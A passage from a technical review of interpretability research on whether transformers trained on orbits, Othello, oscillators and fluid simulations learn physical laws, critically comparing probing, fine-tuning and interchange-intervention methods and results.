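In Othello, 99.9% of the transformer's chosen moves were legal, but its R-IB was 0.70 and its D-IB 0.62. An untrained transformer fine-tuned in the same way scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not improved either score. The trained transformer was more likely to confuse two boards if they allowed the same next moves. This fits Rofin and colleagues' finding that squares with no effect on the next legal move are harder to read from an Othello network.

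Training did help when there were more labels. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned transformers to report which player had more pieces, the one already trained to predict moves reached 95.6% accuracy, and the one with no earlier training reached 75.4%. The answer depends on the whole board, so the trained network had learned something about the board that the two measures did not detect.

Vafa and colleagues say that networks with better scores on the inductive bias probe also learned such tasks better. They support this with correlations between accuracy and the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB), but they omit the signs. For a task about pieces on the edge of the board, they report 0.96. Recalculating it from their published tables gives −0.96, so networks with a higher ratio did worse. Much of this is due to one untrained network that was close to guessing at random, which gave it a D-IB of 0.99 and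 therefore a very large ratio. These correlations are not evidence that the inductive bias probe predicts how well a network will learn a new task.

#### Why not use an ordinary probe?

Vafa and colleagues give several reasons for not simply fitting a probe to the activations, including that the network may not use the information the probe extracts. A probe's result also depends on how the researcher writes down the state. In earlier work on Othello, probes gave different results when pieces were labeled "black or white" than when they were labeled "mine or the opponent's", although both labelings describe the same board. The inductive bias probe depends only on whether two states are equal, so it avoids this choice.

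They also cite the unsettled question of how flexible a probe should be, and doubts about whether a network's internal mechanisms reveal how it will behave on new data. Their method tests how a network learns rather than what its fixed activations contain.

### How fine-tuning can change what it measures

Internò and colleagues replied in February 2026 that fine-tuning is a poor way to test what a network encodes because it changes the network. The network may encode a physical quantity before fine-tuning and lose it during the test.

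Suppose, for example, that a pretrained unit computes h = p + q, and the new task is to output p + q. In the fine-tuning data, p varies but q is always zero. The variation in p is enough for a probe on the frozen unit to learn the correct output weight, 1, so the probe's output is also correct when q is not zero.

If we train the whole network instead, the prediction is

ŷ = w(ap + bq)

where a and b start at 1 and the new output weight w starts at 0. The gradient changes w and a, but b stays at 1 because q never appears in the data. With small training steps, w² − a² keeps its starting value of −1. Training therefore stops when wa = 1, with w ≈ 0.79 and a ≈ 1.27. The network now fits the fine-tuning data perfectly but outputs 0.79q where it should output q. Researchers call this feature distortion. The hidden unit has adapted to the new data in one direction and not in the other, and the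 output weight suits only the first.

To avoid distortion, Internò and colleagues propose a protocol called PhyIP. It freezes the network, fits a single ridge regression to predict a physical quantity from one layer's activations, and uses the same regression weights at every time step. They train this probe on ordinary held-out simulations, then test it on simulations with conditions absent from both its training data and the network's. Finally, they use symbolic regression to fit a formula to the probe's outputs.

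#### A bound on the probe's error

Internò and colleagues back the protocol with a mathematical argument that good prediction makes physical quantities linearly readable. Let x be the state, s a physical quantity calculated from it, and Δs the change in s over one time step. They derive a bound for some fixed matrix W:

⟨‖Wh − Δs‖²⟩ ≤ C₁ε + C₂K²Var(x) + O(Δt⁴)

Here ε is the network's mean squared error in predicting the next state. K measures how quickly the gradient of s changes from state to state, and Var(x) is the spread of the states. C₁ and C₂ are constants, and the last term is small for short time steps.

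Over a short time, Δs is roughly the gradient of s times the change in the state. The network predicts that change as g(h), which is roughly Jh for some matrix J. Multiplying J by the average gradient gives the weights W. The first term in the probe's error comes from any error in the network's prediction of the change in the state, and the second comes from any difference between the gradient in a particular state and the average.

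The bound assumes that the quantity s is smooth, with a gradient of limited size, and that the network adds a predicted change g(h) to the current state, with g(0) = 0. It also assumes that g is close to linear over the whole range of activations, because the derivation drops the error from replacing g(h) with Jh.

Even when these assumptions hold, the bound covers only changes in s, not its value. The energy of the frictionless oscillator never changes, so Δs is always zero. A probe whose weights are all zero predicts Δs perfectly from any network, trained or not, but learns nothing about the energy. Internò and colleagues probed for the values of energies and forces, which the bound doesn't cover.

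The orbit transformer also has the wrong form. It outputs probabilities for bins instead of adding a change to the current position. Internò and colleagues read its activations before the tenth of its twelve blocks, which leaves three nonlinear blocks between the activations and the output.

### Forces in the frozen transformer

Internò and colleagues repeated Vafa and colleagues' orbit experiment and tried several readouts for the force. The table gives the averages over 50 test sets.

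| Method | Correlation with true force | Average percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on raw inputs | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| PhyIP (one linear probe, frozen network) | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Small nonlinear network, frozen network | 0.88 | 22.5% |
| Linear probe with weights that vary over time | 0.96 | 12.1% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 0.05 | 81.5% |

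Full fine-tuning changed the weights in the middle and later blocks by about 10% and those in the first five blocks by less than 2%. CKA similarity between activations before and after fine-tuning stayed near 1 in the early blocks but fell below 0.2 in the strongly modified ones. For Jupiter, the fine-tuned network's predicted forces correlated at about −0.9 with the true ones, so it predicted that the sun pushes the planet away.

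Internò and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning erased the network's encoding of physics. Among the 20% of units whose weights changed most, the best single-unit correlation with speed or radius dropped by about 0.15, while the correlation with mass did not drop. They attribute this to the fine-tuning data, which came from a single solar system. The star's mass was the same in every example and the rescaled forces were close to 1, so fitting the data did not require the network to track the quantities that make forces differ.

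The experiment shows that full fine-tuning can give very poor results on a network even when a probe can read forces from it well, but it doesn't show that distortion caused the whole gap.

The probe and the fine-tuned network appear to have been trained on different labels. Internò and colleagues list 10,000 trajectories for training the probe, while the fine-tuning data covered one star. A fair comparison would fit the probe to the same few labels, or fine-tune the network on the same 10,000 trajectories. Fine-tuning just the last layer gave a correlation of only 0.65, even though freezing nearly all the weights allows little distortion. This suggests that the difference in labels matters.

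The fine-tuning also used a higher learning rate than the original experiment. Internò and colleagues list a rate of 0.001, while Vafa and colleagues tried rates up to 0.0005 and found that 0.0002 worked best on validation data. A higher rate means larger training steps, which move the weights further from their pretrained values.

Low CKA doesn't prove erasure either, since rescaling alone can lower it. Many units together could also still encode speed and radius despite the drop of 0.15 in the best single unit. Fitting a new linear probe to the fine-tuned network's activations would test this directly.

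The narrow data also cannot explain the formulas in Vafa and colleagues' table. Internò and colleagues contrast their result with the formula for Galaxy 1 and argue that the fine-tuned network could not express the inverse-square law because it had lost information about the radius. But that formula came from the network fine-tuned on about 9,000 systems, with stars of many different masses.

#### How good is the frozen reading?

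The probe's score of 0.91 also has problems. Internò and colleagues chose the best layer on the same 50 test sets as the final score, and they don't report a probe on an untrained transformer. In our solar system, the probe did well for most planets, but its correlation was only about 0.4 for Venus, and its error for Uranus was about 70%.

The formula recovered from the probe is also less Newtonian than it looks. Symbolic regression returned several candidates. The simplest one listed, F ≈ 1/(1/r + 1.16), grows with distance. The best was

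F ≈ 0.1/r² + sin(…)

where Internò and colleagues treat the sine term as residual noise. At the Earth's distance from the sun, r = 1, the first term is 0.1, and at r = 10 it is only 0.001. A sine can be anywhere between −1 and 1, so unless it happens to be tiny, it outweighs the inverse-square term for most of the planets. The inverse-square term also contains neither mass. The search found a term with the right dependence on distance, which is more than Vafa and colleagues found, but it did not recover Newton's law.

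### Energy in three fluid simulations

Internò and colleagues also applied PhyIP to networks that predict the next step of a fluid simulation. The three simulations model a turbulent layer of gas that cools by radiation, the outer part of a red supergiant star, and a supernova. In each, the probe's target was the internal energy, or heat energy, of the gas.

The comparison is between U-Nets, which squeeze a field through a narrow middle layer and expand it again, and Fourier neural operators (FNOs), which break a field down into waves. UNetConvNext is a modern U-Net. The table gives the correlation for test simulations with new conditions.

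| Simulation | Next-step prediction error | Linear probe | Fine-tuning all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbulent layer | 0.19 for U-Nets, 0.50 for FNOs | 0.83 (U-Nets) | Slightly worse than the probe |
| Red supergiant | 0.020 for UNetConvNext, 0.051 for FNO | 0.91 (UNetConvNext) | No better than the probe |
| Supernova | 0.30–0.37 for all networks | About 0.2 at best | 0.71 |

For the turbulent layer and the supergiant, fine-tuning was no more accurate than the probe, but its accuracy did not collapse as it did in the orbit experiment. How much fine-tuning distorts the result therefore depends on the task and the data.

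In the supernova, fine-tuning had the opposite effect. All the networks predicted the explosion badly, and the probe's average error for the energy was 140%. Fine-tuning cut the error to 18%. Internò and colleagues argue that it taught the network the answer and made a failed model look competent. This is a weakness of fine-tuning tests, and researchers could check for it by fine-tuning an untrained copy, as Vafa and colleagues did for Othello. If the untrained copy also reached 0.71, the original training would have contributed nothing to the score.

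Internò and colleagues take the three results to suggest that linear probes can recover physical quantities only from networks that predict well. But the supernova's energy is also a more complicated target, because it comes from a table of the properties of nuclear matter, while the turbulent layer's energy follows from a simple formula. Either this or the network's poor predictions could explain why the probe failed.

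#### Recovering a formula that was already in the data

For the turbulent layer, symbolic regression on the probe's readings gave E ≈ 1.48P, where P is the pressure. The true relation is E = P/(γ − 1), which is E = 1.5P for this gas (γ = 5/3). Internò and colleagues count this agreement to within 2% as a success.

The network receives pressure as one of its four input fields and has to predict it at the next step. The probe's target is the total pressure multiplied by 1.5. Recovering this formula shows that the network keeps track of pressure, which its training loss requires. The factor of 1.5 came from the labels used to fit the probe, so recovering it doesn't show that the network has discovered a law about energy.

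A correlation of 0.83 is low here, because adding up the input pressure and multiplying by 1.5 would give the energy exactly at the current step and, if the gas cools only slightly between steps, almost exactly at the next. The probe's average error was 37%.

This makes the supergiant's raw-input correlation of only 0.25 puzzling, because the best formula for the probe's readings there was again mostly pressure, E ≈ 1.45P + 0.42ρv², where ρ is the density and v the radial velocity. The number of inputs may explain the low correlation. Five fields on a 64 × 64 × 64 grid amount to 1.3 million numbers, and only three simulations were available to fit the probe. If every number had its own weight, the regression would have had to give all the pressures the same weight and everything else a weight of zero. The fixed ridge penalty may also have made the fit worse.

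A fairer baseline would use the average of each input field, which leaves only five weights to fit. If this baseline matched the probe on the activations, the gap between 0.25 and 0.91 would show only that the network produces a more compact summary of its inputs.

The second term in the supergiant formula is also doubtful. Internò and colleagues interpret 0.42ρv² as a correction for kinetic energy and note that its units are right. But internal energy by definition excludes the kinetic energy of the gas's bulk motion. The term may help the readings track the true energy because fast-moving gas tends to be hot, in which case it would reflect a useful correlation in these stars rather than a law.

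### Whether a readable force answers the objection

Even a perfect reading of the force from the frozen transformer would not refute Vafa and colleagues' main claim. They asked whether the transformer extrapolates to new tasks as Newton's theory would, while Internò and colleagues asked whether the force can be read from its activations. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), which looks for the cause of the transformer's failure, blurs this difference. It says Vafa and colleagues found that forces "fail to emerge in its internal representations", but they never measured those representations directly.

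A network that predicts orbits by Kepler's geometry could still have readable forces. The acceleration of a planet is the force on it divided by its mass. For a short time step Δt, it is approximately

(xₜ₊₁ − 2xₜ + xₜ₋₁)/Δt²

which is a weighted sum of three positions. If a layer encodes the previous, current and predicted positions linearly, a linear probe can read the acceleration from it, however the network arrived at its prediction. Good orbit prediction can therefore make forces readable without any law of gravity.

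Other experiments confirm that a model can generalise poorly even when a probe can read the relevant quantity from it. Liao and Cao trained twelve models from which a probe could recover the relevant conserved quantity with an R² of 1.00, but only six generalised.

*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) studied a closer parallel to the orbit transformer, a transformer trained on seven geometric tasks about 5,075 real cities, such as computing the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. The transformer received only arbitrary codes for the cities, not their coordinates. After training, the leading principal components of its activations showed a recognisable map of the world.

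Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the transformer on one task at a time to teach it where they were. The fine-tuning data also contained a few examples of the other tasks, as well as examples from the original training to keep the network from forgetting the old cities. The network could use the new cities in the other tasks when it learned them through angles, but only for distances when it learned them through distances.

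The result is a problem for both sides of the dispute. The network had the map from the start but didn't always use it for new cities, so researchers can't use a successful probe to predict how a network will generalise. But a researcher who had fine-tuned only on distances might have concluded that the network had no map. A fine-tuning test needs many different tasks before researchers can conclude much from a failure. The inductive bias probe uses many functions, but the force experiments use only one.

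Vafa and colleagues also have one set of results that distortion can't explain, because no weights changed. They prompted three large language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a planet's path and the force at ten of its 450 points, and asked for the force at the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. However, they didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces, and the models date from 2025, so the result is weak evidence of how current models would do.

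Internò and Klindt, who co-wrote PhyIP, have since become more cautious about linear probes. In a paper with Kutluozen, they call high probe accuracy "too permissive" a test. Testing on new conditions helps, but not always. In their simulation, the untrained network did worse than the trained one on new conditions when the layer was narrow, but almost as well when it was wide. The orbit transformer's layers are 768 units wide, so the missing comparison with an untrained transformer matters more.

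Vafa and colleagues do not appear to have published a response to Internò and colleagues. Researchers could narrow the disagreement using the existing transformer. They could train a linear probe, a lightly fine-tuned copy and a fully fine-tuned copy on the same labels, repeat all three with an untrained transformer, and test every version on stars and orbits outside the range of those labels. If the probe still did much better than the fine-tuned copies, distortion from fine-tuning would be the likely reason. If the probe also failed, the small number of labels would explain the strange forces better than any effect of fine-tuning on the network.

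## What probes show about how networks predict motion

Fine-tuning the orbit transformer and probing it for force did not settle how it makes its predictions. A more direct approach is to list the ways it could calculate them and look for the intermediate quantities each would need. Some researchers conclude from this kind of evidence that such transformers use Kepler's geometry, and that a shorter memory makes them use Newton's forces instead.

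### Telling methods apart by their intermediates

In an example from Kantamneni and colleagues, a network receives x₁ = 2 and y₁ = 6, which follow the rule y = wx, and must predict y₂ for x₂ = 5. It can calculate w = y₁/x₁ = 3 and multiply by x₂, or calculate x₂/x₁ = 2.5 and multiply by y₁. Both methods give 15, and they agree for any other numbers, so the outputs can't show which method the network uses. But only the first method calculates w, so a probe for w may distinguish them.

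For a planet, the Newtonian method needs the force. If r is the planet's position relative to the sun, then for a short time step Δt

rₜ₊₁ ≈ 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ + (F/m)Δt²

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the force F, divided by the planet's mass m, bends it. Two past positions are enough to predict the next one.

The Keplerian method fits an ellipse to the past positions and continues along it. Every ellipse with the sun at one focus satisfies

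|r| + e_x x + e_y y = p

for some constants e_x, e_y and p. Three unknowns require three positions, so two past positions can't determine the ellipse by geometry alone. The natural quantities to probe for are the ellipse's half-length a, its half-width b and the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector, which points along the long axis and has a length proportional to the ellipse's elongation.

### Positions as 7,000 separate symbols

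In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues first examined the inputs to the orbit transformer, which has a learned embedding for each of 7,000 coordinate bins. A linear readout of position from these embeddings has an R² of only about 0.86.

An R² of 0.86 leaves a large error in physical terms. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026), a later study with the same number of bins, divides a range of 100 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the sun) into bins 0.014 AU wide. If we count every bin equally, an R² of 0.86 over that range means a typical error of 11 AU, more than Saturn's distance from the sun.

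The embeddings need not follow the order of the bins, because the classification loss does not depend on that order. For each prediction, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct bin. If the planet is in bin 3,500, the loss is the same whether the network puts the remaining probability on bin 3,501 or bin 1. Renumbering the bins at random, in both the inputs and the targets, would give an equivalent training problem. The network can learn which bins are neighbours only from the data, for example because planets in neighbouring bins move to similar places.

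This takes many examples of each bin. Liu and colleagues tested it with points on a one-dimensional sine wave, varying the numbers of bins and training tokens. The average number of examples per bin is the number of tokens divided by the number of bins.

| Training tokens | Examples per bin, 128 bins | Examples per bin, 7,000 bins |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 78 | 1.4 |
| 1 million | 7,800 | 143 |
| 100 million | 781,000 | 14,300 |

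With 10,000 tokens, the 128-bin network learned a better map of positions than the 7,000-bin network. With a million, the 7,000-bin network still did noticeably better on its training data than on new data, while the gap for the 128-bin network was negligible. Between one million and 100 million tokens, the 7,000-bin network kept improving and the 128-bin network gained little. A classification loss can therefore produce a good map if each bin has enough examples.

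The orbit transformer may still encode the order of the bins despite its score of 0.86. Its embeddings might lie on a curve that a linear readout can't fully unroll, like the helix in the nuclear networks. It also predicts the next position almost perfectly, so its later layers must handle neighbouring bins well. The score is also far above chance, since a linear readout fitted to 7,000 random embeddings of 768 numbers each would explain about 11% (768/7,000) of the variance in the positions it was fitted to.

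In the blog post *Physics 2*, Liu used similar bins for points moving around circles of different sizes. After seeing ten points, the larger transformers continued the motion correctly for a few steps. Later points stayed near the circle but jumped around it. Liu suggests the network had learned that the radius is conserved but couldn't keep following the law of motion. But the training sequences had 50 points and the generated paths ran to 100, so some of the jumping may come from going beyond the trained length.

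### Continuous coordinates and noisy contexts

Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with ordinary numbers and the classification loss with squared error. Under squared error, the penalty for missing by one bin's width is 10,000 times smaller than the penalty for missing by 100 widths. The network also no longer has to learn a map of space, because its inputs are already coordinates. A linear probe could recover them even from a random first layer.

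Continuous coordinates cause a different problem. To forecast many steps ahead, the transformer must use its own predictions as inputs, so errors can build up. If each step inflated the orbit's radius by 1%, the radius would be 1.6 times its correct value after 50 steps and 2.7 times after 100. In the experiments, the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity.

The remedy was to add random noise to the past positions during training while keeping the true next position as the target:

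L = Σᵢ ‖rᵢ₊₁ − f(rᵢ + σεᵢ, …, r₀ + σε₀)‖²

Here f is the network, each ε is a normally distributed random vector and σ sets the size of the noise. The network learns to predict well from slightly wrong inputs, as it must when it runs on its own output. Forecasts were best at σ = 0.1. Errors still accumulated when the noise was smaller, and larger noise obscured the motion.

Liu and colleagues then compared the two formats by giving each network 50 positions and measuring its average error over the next 50. With the best noise level, the continuous version beat the best classifier at every size of training set. Without noise, it could do worse than the best classifier when data were plentiful, as they were for the original orbit transformer. Changing the loss and the input format was therefore not enough to improve forecasts with that much data. Liu and colleagues tuned the number of bins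 for the classifiers and the noise for the continuous networks, so noisy contexts might have helped the classifiers too.

### Long and short contexts

Forecasting accurately from continuous coordinates was still not enough to make the network Newtonian. Liu and colleagues varied the transformer's context length (the number of past positions it could use) and fitted linear probes for force and for the shape of the ellipse. They kept the best probe score from any part of the network.

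| Context length | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 positions | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

At intermediate lengths, the scores changed steadily from one pattern to the other. Liu and colleagues conclude that transformers with short contexts calculate forces and that those with long contexts fit ellipses. The long-context networks also made better forecasts, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the ellipse method being less sensitive to noise.

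When the network sees only two positions, the high score for force almost follows from accurate prediction. The difference between the predicted position and a straight-line continuation of the two inputs is the effect of the force. As with the original orbit transformer, a linear probe can therefore read the acceleration, F/m, from any layer that linearly encodes both inputs and the prediction. With 100 positions, the network can predict without keeping the previous position in the same activation, which may explain the lower score.

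A short context still contains enough information to determine the ellipse. Two positions a known time apart give the velocity, and the position, velocity and sun's mass together determine the whole orbit. The probe scores therefore show which quantities are easier to read linearly, not which ones the network could work out. Each quantity also has an R² of about 0.9 in the network that supposedly uses the other method. Probing untrained networks with the same two context lengths would show how much of that 0.9 requires training.

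The conclusion about which method each network uses rests on probes, and editing the networks' activations would test it better. If a network calculates forces, raising the encoded F/m by δ should move the next predicted position by δΔt². The same edit should have much less effect in a network that follows an ellipse.

The Keplerian network isn't a clear case of surface pattern matching either. A planet's energy per unit of mass is −GM/(2a), where M is the sun's mass, so a network that encodes the orbit's half-length a also encodes a conserved quantity. The Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector is conserved too. The ellipse method is limited, however, because it works for a planet and a star but not for, say, three bodies of similar mass.

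In the blog post *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu says that several world models can predict the same motion equally well, and that only more varied conditions can distinguish them. Fitting ellipses fails for chaotic motion, while Newton's laws cover both elliptical and chaotic motion. Liu therefore suggests training on more varied tasks as another way to get Newtonian networks, and advises against strictly limiting context in applications such as video, where consistency depends on the distant past. The paper speculates that Newtonian networks would cope better with unfamiliar situations, but long contexts do better in the forecasts it reports.

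### Loss, input format and attention window

The move from bins to coordinates changed both the loss and the input format, so its effects can't be attributed to either alone. Researchers could separate the two by training two more networks. One would take coordinates as inputs and predict bins, so it would be given the map but trained with a classification loss. The other would take bins as inputs and predict coordinates, so it would have to learn the map from squared error.

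The context-length result more clearly comes from the architecture. One network encodes force better and the other encodes the ellipse better because their attention windows differ. The loss can't explain the difference, since both networks learned from squared error on continuous coordinates.

Christou and colleagues instead kept the bins and the classification loss and changed other parts of the design. They trained transformers on 100,000 single-planet systems, then had them forecast 128 steps. The table gives averages over three training runs. Drift is the change in the predicted planet's angular momentum, which should stay constant.

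| Version | Squared position error (AU²) | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| With a loss term for angular momentum | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| With positions relative to the star | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Relative positions plus a module for pairs of bodies | 0.06 | 0.61 |

Adding a loss term and changing the coordinates each cut the error. But the plain version's results varied so much between runs that their standard deviation, 1.64, was larger than their average. The most accurate version drifted more than the simpler one with relative positions, so better forecasts didn't always mean better conservation.

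It is less clear whether the angular-momentum term helped because angular momentum is conserved. The version trained with this term beat the plain version in all five runs, but it beat a version trained on a non-conserved quantity in only three. The angular-momentum labels also depend on velocities and masses, which the plain version never received. When Christou and colleagues gave both versions these values as inputs, the average error was 0.14 with the term and 0.23 without it, and the term helped in three of five runs.

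Christou and colleagues also tested a loss term that trains the network to predict how each body's activation will change by the next frame. They then fine-tuned networks on 25 force labels per orbit. For the Earth, the term raised the agreement between predicted and true force directions from 0.56 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect. A loss can therefore make force easier to learn even when it uses no force labels. However, this result comes from one training run, and they chose the Earth as an example after seeing the results.

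### The harmonic oscillator as an earlier test

In 2024, Kantamneni and colleagues applied the same reasoning to a mass on a spring, using stronger tests than probing alone. Their transformers receive a series of positions and velocities at equal time steps and predict the next pair. The frequency ω and the time step Δt vary between series, so the transformers have to infer their effect from context.

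The state s = (x, v) changes at the rate As, where the matrix A has rows (0, 1) and (−ω², −2γ), and γ is the damping strength. Kantamneni and colleagues considered three numerical methods for finding the next state.

| Method | Next state | Quantity to probe for |
|---|---|---|
| Linear multistep | A weighted sum of past states and their rates of change | AΔt |
| Taylor expansion | (I + AΔt + (AΔt)²/2 + (AΔt)³/6 + …)s | (AΔt)³ |
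| Matrix exponential | e^(AΔt) s | e^(AΔt) |

The matrix exponential is exact. With ω = 1 and no damping, it rotates (x, v) through the angle Δt. The other two are good approximations only for short time steps, and the steps in the undamped data ranged up to a full period. For example, a mass that starts at rest at x = 1 is at x = −1 half a period later, but a third-order Taylor expansion gives x = −3.9.

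Kantamneni and colleagues trained 25 transformers of different sizes on undamped oscillators and applied their four criteria to each method.

| Criterion | Multistep | Taylor | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best R² of a probe for the quantity | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation between encoding and accuracy | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Largest share of a hidden state's variance that the quantity explains | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
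| Transformers that still beat guessing after an edit | 11 of 25 | 11 of 25 | 18 of 25 |

For the edit, they used a regression to predict a hidden state from the method's quantity, replaced the real hidden state with the prediction and let the transformer continue. They also recalculated the quantity for a different time step or frequency and checked whether the output changed to match. The matrix exponential did best in both tests.

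The probe scores for the other two methods are probably by-products of the transformers encoding e^(AΔt). When Kantamneni and colleagues built artificial hidden states from e^(AΔt) alone, probes for those methods' quantities scored about as well as they had on the real transformers.

The results favour an exact rule over short-step approximations, but they don't identify a unique formula. An undamped oscillator also obeys

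sₙ₊₁ = 2cos(ωΔt) sₙ − sₙ₋₁

which is exact for any time step and needs only one number besides the last two states. That number, 2cos(ωΔt), is the sum of the two diagonal entries of e^(AΔt). A transformer using this rule would therefore encode part of the matrix exponential, and an edit that recalculated the matrix for a new time step would change the number correctly too. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that the transformers may combine the matrix exponential with other methods.

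With light damping, the evidence was much weaker. The best probe for the matrix exponential had an R² of 0.54, and the three quantities together explained less than a quarter of the variance in any hidden state. The time steps in these experiments were at most a thirteenth of a period. Even at the longest step, the third-order Taylor expansion for an undamped mass released from x = 1 is off by only about 0.002, so accurate predictions are little evidence for one method over another. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that the transformers may have used a method that wasn't on their list.

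Transformers trained only on lightly damped oscillators, which swing back and forth, also predicted heavily damped ones, which return to rest without swinging. This suggests that the transformers learned a general rule, since the same matrix rule covers both kinds of motion even though their explicit formulas look quite different.

### What later work changes

Later studies support the broad idea that transformers estimate a transition rule from the context and then apply it. *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context* (2026) reports that transformers first combine observations from different times to reconstruct the full state, then use how often one state follows another to estimate how the system evolves. The estimated rule had nearly the same dominant timescales as the true one.

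The two-number state of the oscillator may be an easy case. In *Transformers as Implicit State Estimators* (2024), a transformer had to predict linear systems without being given the transition matrix. With two-dimensional states, it did almost as well as a Kalman filter, a standard estimation method, that was given the matrix. With eight-dimensional states, it did much worse, at about the level of stochastic gradient descent. *In-Context Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems with Transformers* (2025) proves that a transformer with suitable weights can approximate the least-squares estimate of such a matrix, but it doesn't show that training finds those weights.

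Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues (2025) found in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* that the architecture can rule out the two-state rule. They studied a single attention head, the unit that combines information from different positions, with no other layers or connections around it. Its weights on past positions are all positive and are then multiplied by the same number, so the resulting coefficients must have the same sign. The two-state rule for an oscillator needs coefficients of 2cos(ωΔt) and −1. These have the same sign only if cos(ωΔt) is negative, as it is for time steps between a quarter and three-quarters of a period.

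The single attention head reproduced a stiff, lightly damped spring with a period just under four time steps, but failed on a softer one with a period longer than four. Two heads could reproduce the softer spring because their outputs can have opposite signs. Practical transformers have many heads and other layers, so the limit on a single head doesn't apply to them directly.

Duthé and colleagues also found that context length determined which calculations were possible, as in the orbit experiments. For two masses joined by springs, a transformer needed three time steps to recover the system's two frequencies when it was given both positions, and four when it was given the position of only one mass.

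An arithmetic experiment shows that intermediate values readable from a network's activations can be misleading. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained transformers to find the digit at position D of a number N written in base B, counting from zero on the right. The textbook method calculates B^D, divides N by it, rounds down and takes the remainder after division by B. The transformers were 99.83% accurate on new combinations of N and B.

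At the token for D, probes recovered B^D with an R² of 1.00 and the quotient N/B^D with an R² of 0.96, while a linear readout of the raw inputs scored only 0.25 and 0.50. The answer was most readable near the end of the network, as expected. These results seemed to show that the network used the textbook method, but probes could already read the quotient well in the untrained network. At this token, training closed at most about a third of the remaining gap to a perfect score.

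Darade and Thorat then replaced the information that the output positions read from the D token with the corresponding information from another problem. Changing N or B in the other problem never changed the answer, as it should have if the output positions were reading the quotient from the D token. When the other problem differed only in D, 99.84% of the answers switched to the correct digit for the new D. The output positions were therefore reading which digit to report, although the quotient was also available at the D token. A search for the most important connections found that N, B and D reached the output along mostly separate routes and combined only there.

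## Encoded quantities that the network does not use

Darade and Thorat tested their transformers by copying information from one problem into another. Liao and Cao ran the same test on networks that predict physical systems, copying the encoded value of a physical quantity from one state to another and checking whether the prediction changed. They found energies that a probe reads almost perfectly but that the network does not use in its prediction. They conclude that the training objective determines whether a network uses such a quantity, but their experiments support this conclusion less well than the finding.

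### Interchange interventions

Researchers call this kind of edit an interchange intervention. It starts from a probe with weights w for some quantity φ. The probe's direction, scaled to length 1, is û = w/‖w‖. The researcher picks a target state s with activation h and a donor state s′ with activation h′, and changes the target's activation to

h̃ = h + [û·(h′ − h)] û

This replaces the component of h along the probe's direction with the donor's component and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged. The probe now gives the same reading for the target as for the donor, because w·h̃ = w·h′.

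The rest of the network then runs on h̃ for one step. Over many pairs of states, the researcher compares the change in the output, Δg, with the difference in the quantity, Δφ = φ(s′) − φ(s). Liao and Cao report the correlation between the two, τ, which is close to 1 if the output changes with the copied value and close to 0 if it doesn't. The slope of Δg against Δφ matters too, because a correlation doesn't measure the size of an effect. An output that always moved by a thousandth of Δφ would also have a τ of 1.

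Consider a pendulum at angle θ with angular velocity ω. In units where its mass, its length and gravity all equal 1, its energy is

H = ω²/2 − cos θ

Suppose the target is a pendulum passing its lowest point with ω = 1, so that H = −0.5. The donor passes the same point with ω = 2, so that H = 1. After the edit, the probe reads an energy of 1 for the target. A network that computes speed from energy would predict an angular velocity of about 2 for the next step, but one that stores ω separately would still predict about 1.

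In Liao and Cao's pendulum networks, the probe for energy had an R² of 1.00, but τ averaged −0.01 over ten training runs. Recurrent networks and transformers gave almost the same result, with an R² of 0.98 and a τ of 0.02.

The untrained four-unit layer from the section on probes shows how this can happen. Its units compute max(0, x), max(0, −x), max(0, v) and max(0, −v), and the energy readout gives all four the same weight. An interchange along the readout's direction therefore adds the same number to every unit. If the target is x = 1, v = 0 and the donor is x = 2, v = 0, the activation changes from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (1.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), and the energy readout rises from 0.35 to 1.45. But an output layer that predicts the next state needs only x, which is the first unit minus the second, and v, which is the third minus the fourth. The interchange changes neither difference, so the prediction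 stays the same.

### Results for six systems

Liao and Cao measured how each edit affected the network's own prediction of the next state and the output of a head, a small additional network that they trained to give the quantity itself.

| System | Quantity | R² of probe | τ for next state | τ for head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Energy | 1.00 | −0.01 | 0.97 |
| Electrical circuit | Energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
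| Particle attracted to a centre | Angular momentum | 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Wave | Energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| | Total momentum | 0.99 | −0.71 | – |
| Kepler orbit | Energy | 0.80 | −0.02 | 0.39 |
| | Angular momentum | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Two masses joined by a spring | Total momentum | 0.98 | −1.02 | – |

The results for energy and angular momentum fit the argument that a network doesn't need these quantities to predict the next state if it receives the full current state. For the pendulum, Liao and Cao also replaced 5 and 16 directions at once, at two different layers, and the prediction still changed no more than when they replaced random directions. This is good evidence that the pendulum networks don't use the energy that a probe can read from them.

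#### What the head shows

Liao and Cao take the difference between the last two columns as evidence that the training objective determines whether a network uses a quantity. But they say they trained the head on frozen activations, which would make the network the same in both columns, with only the output attached to it differing.

A head that outputs the energy has to respond to the direction that encodes it. Suppose the head is a linear regression fitted in the same way as the probe. Its weights are then w, so the interchange changes its output by exactly the difference between the two probe readings. If the probe is accurate, τ must be close to 1.

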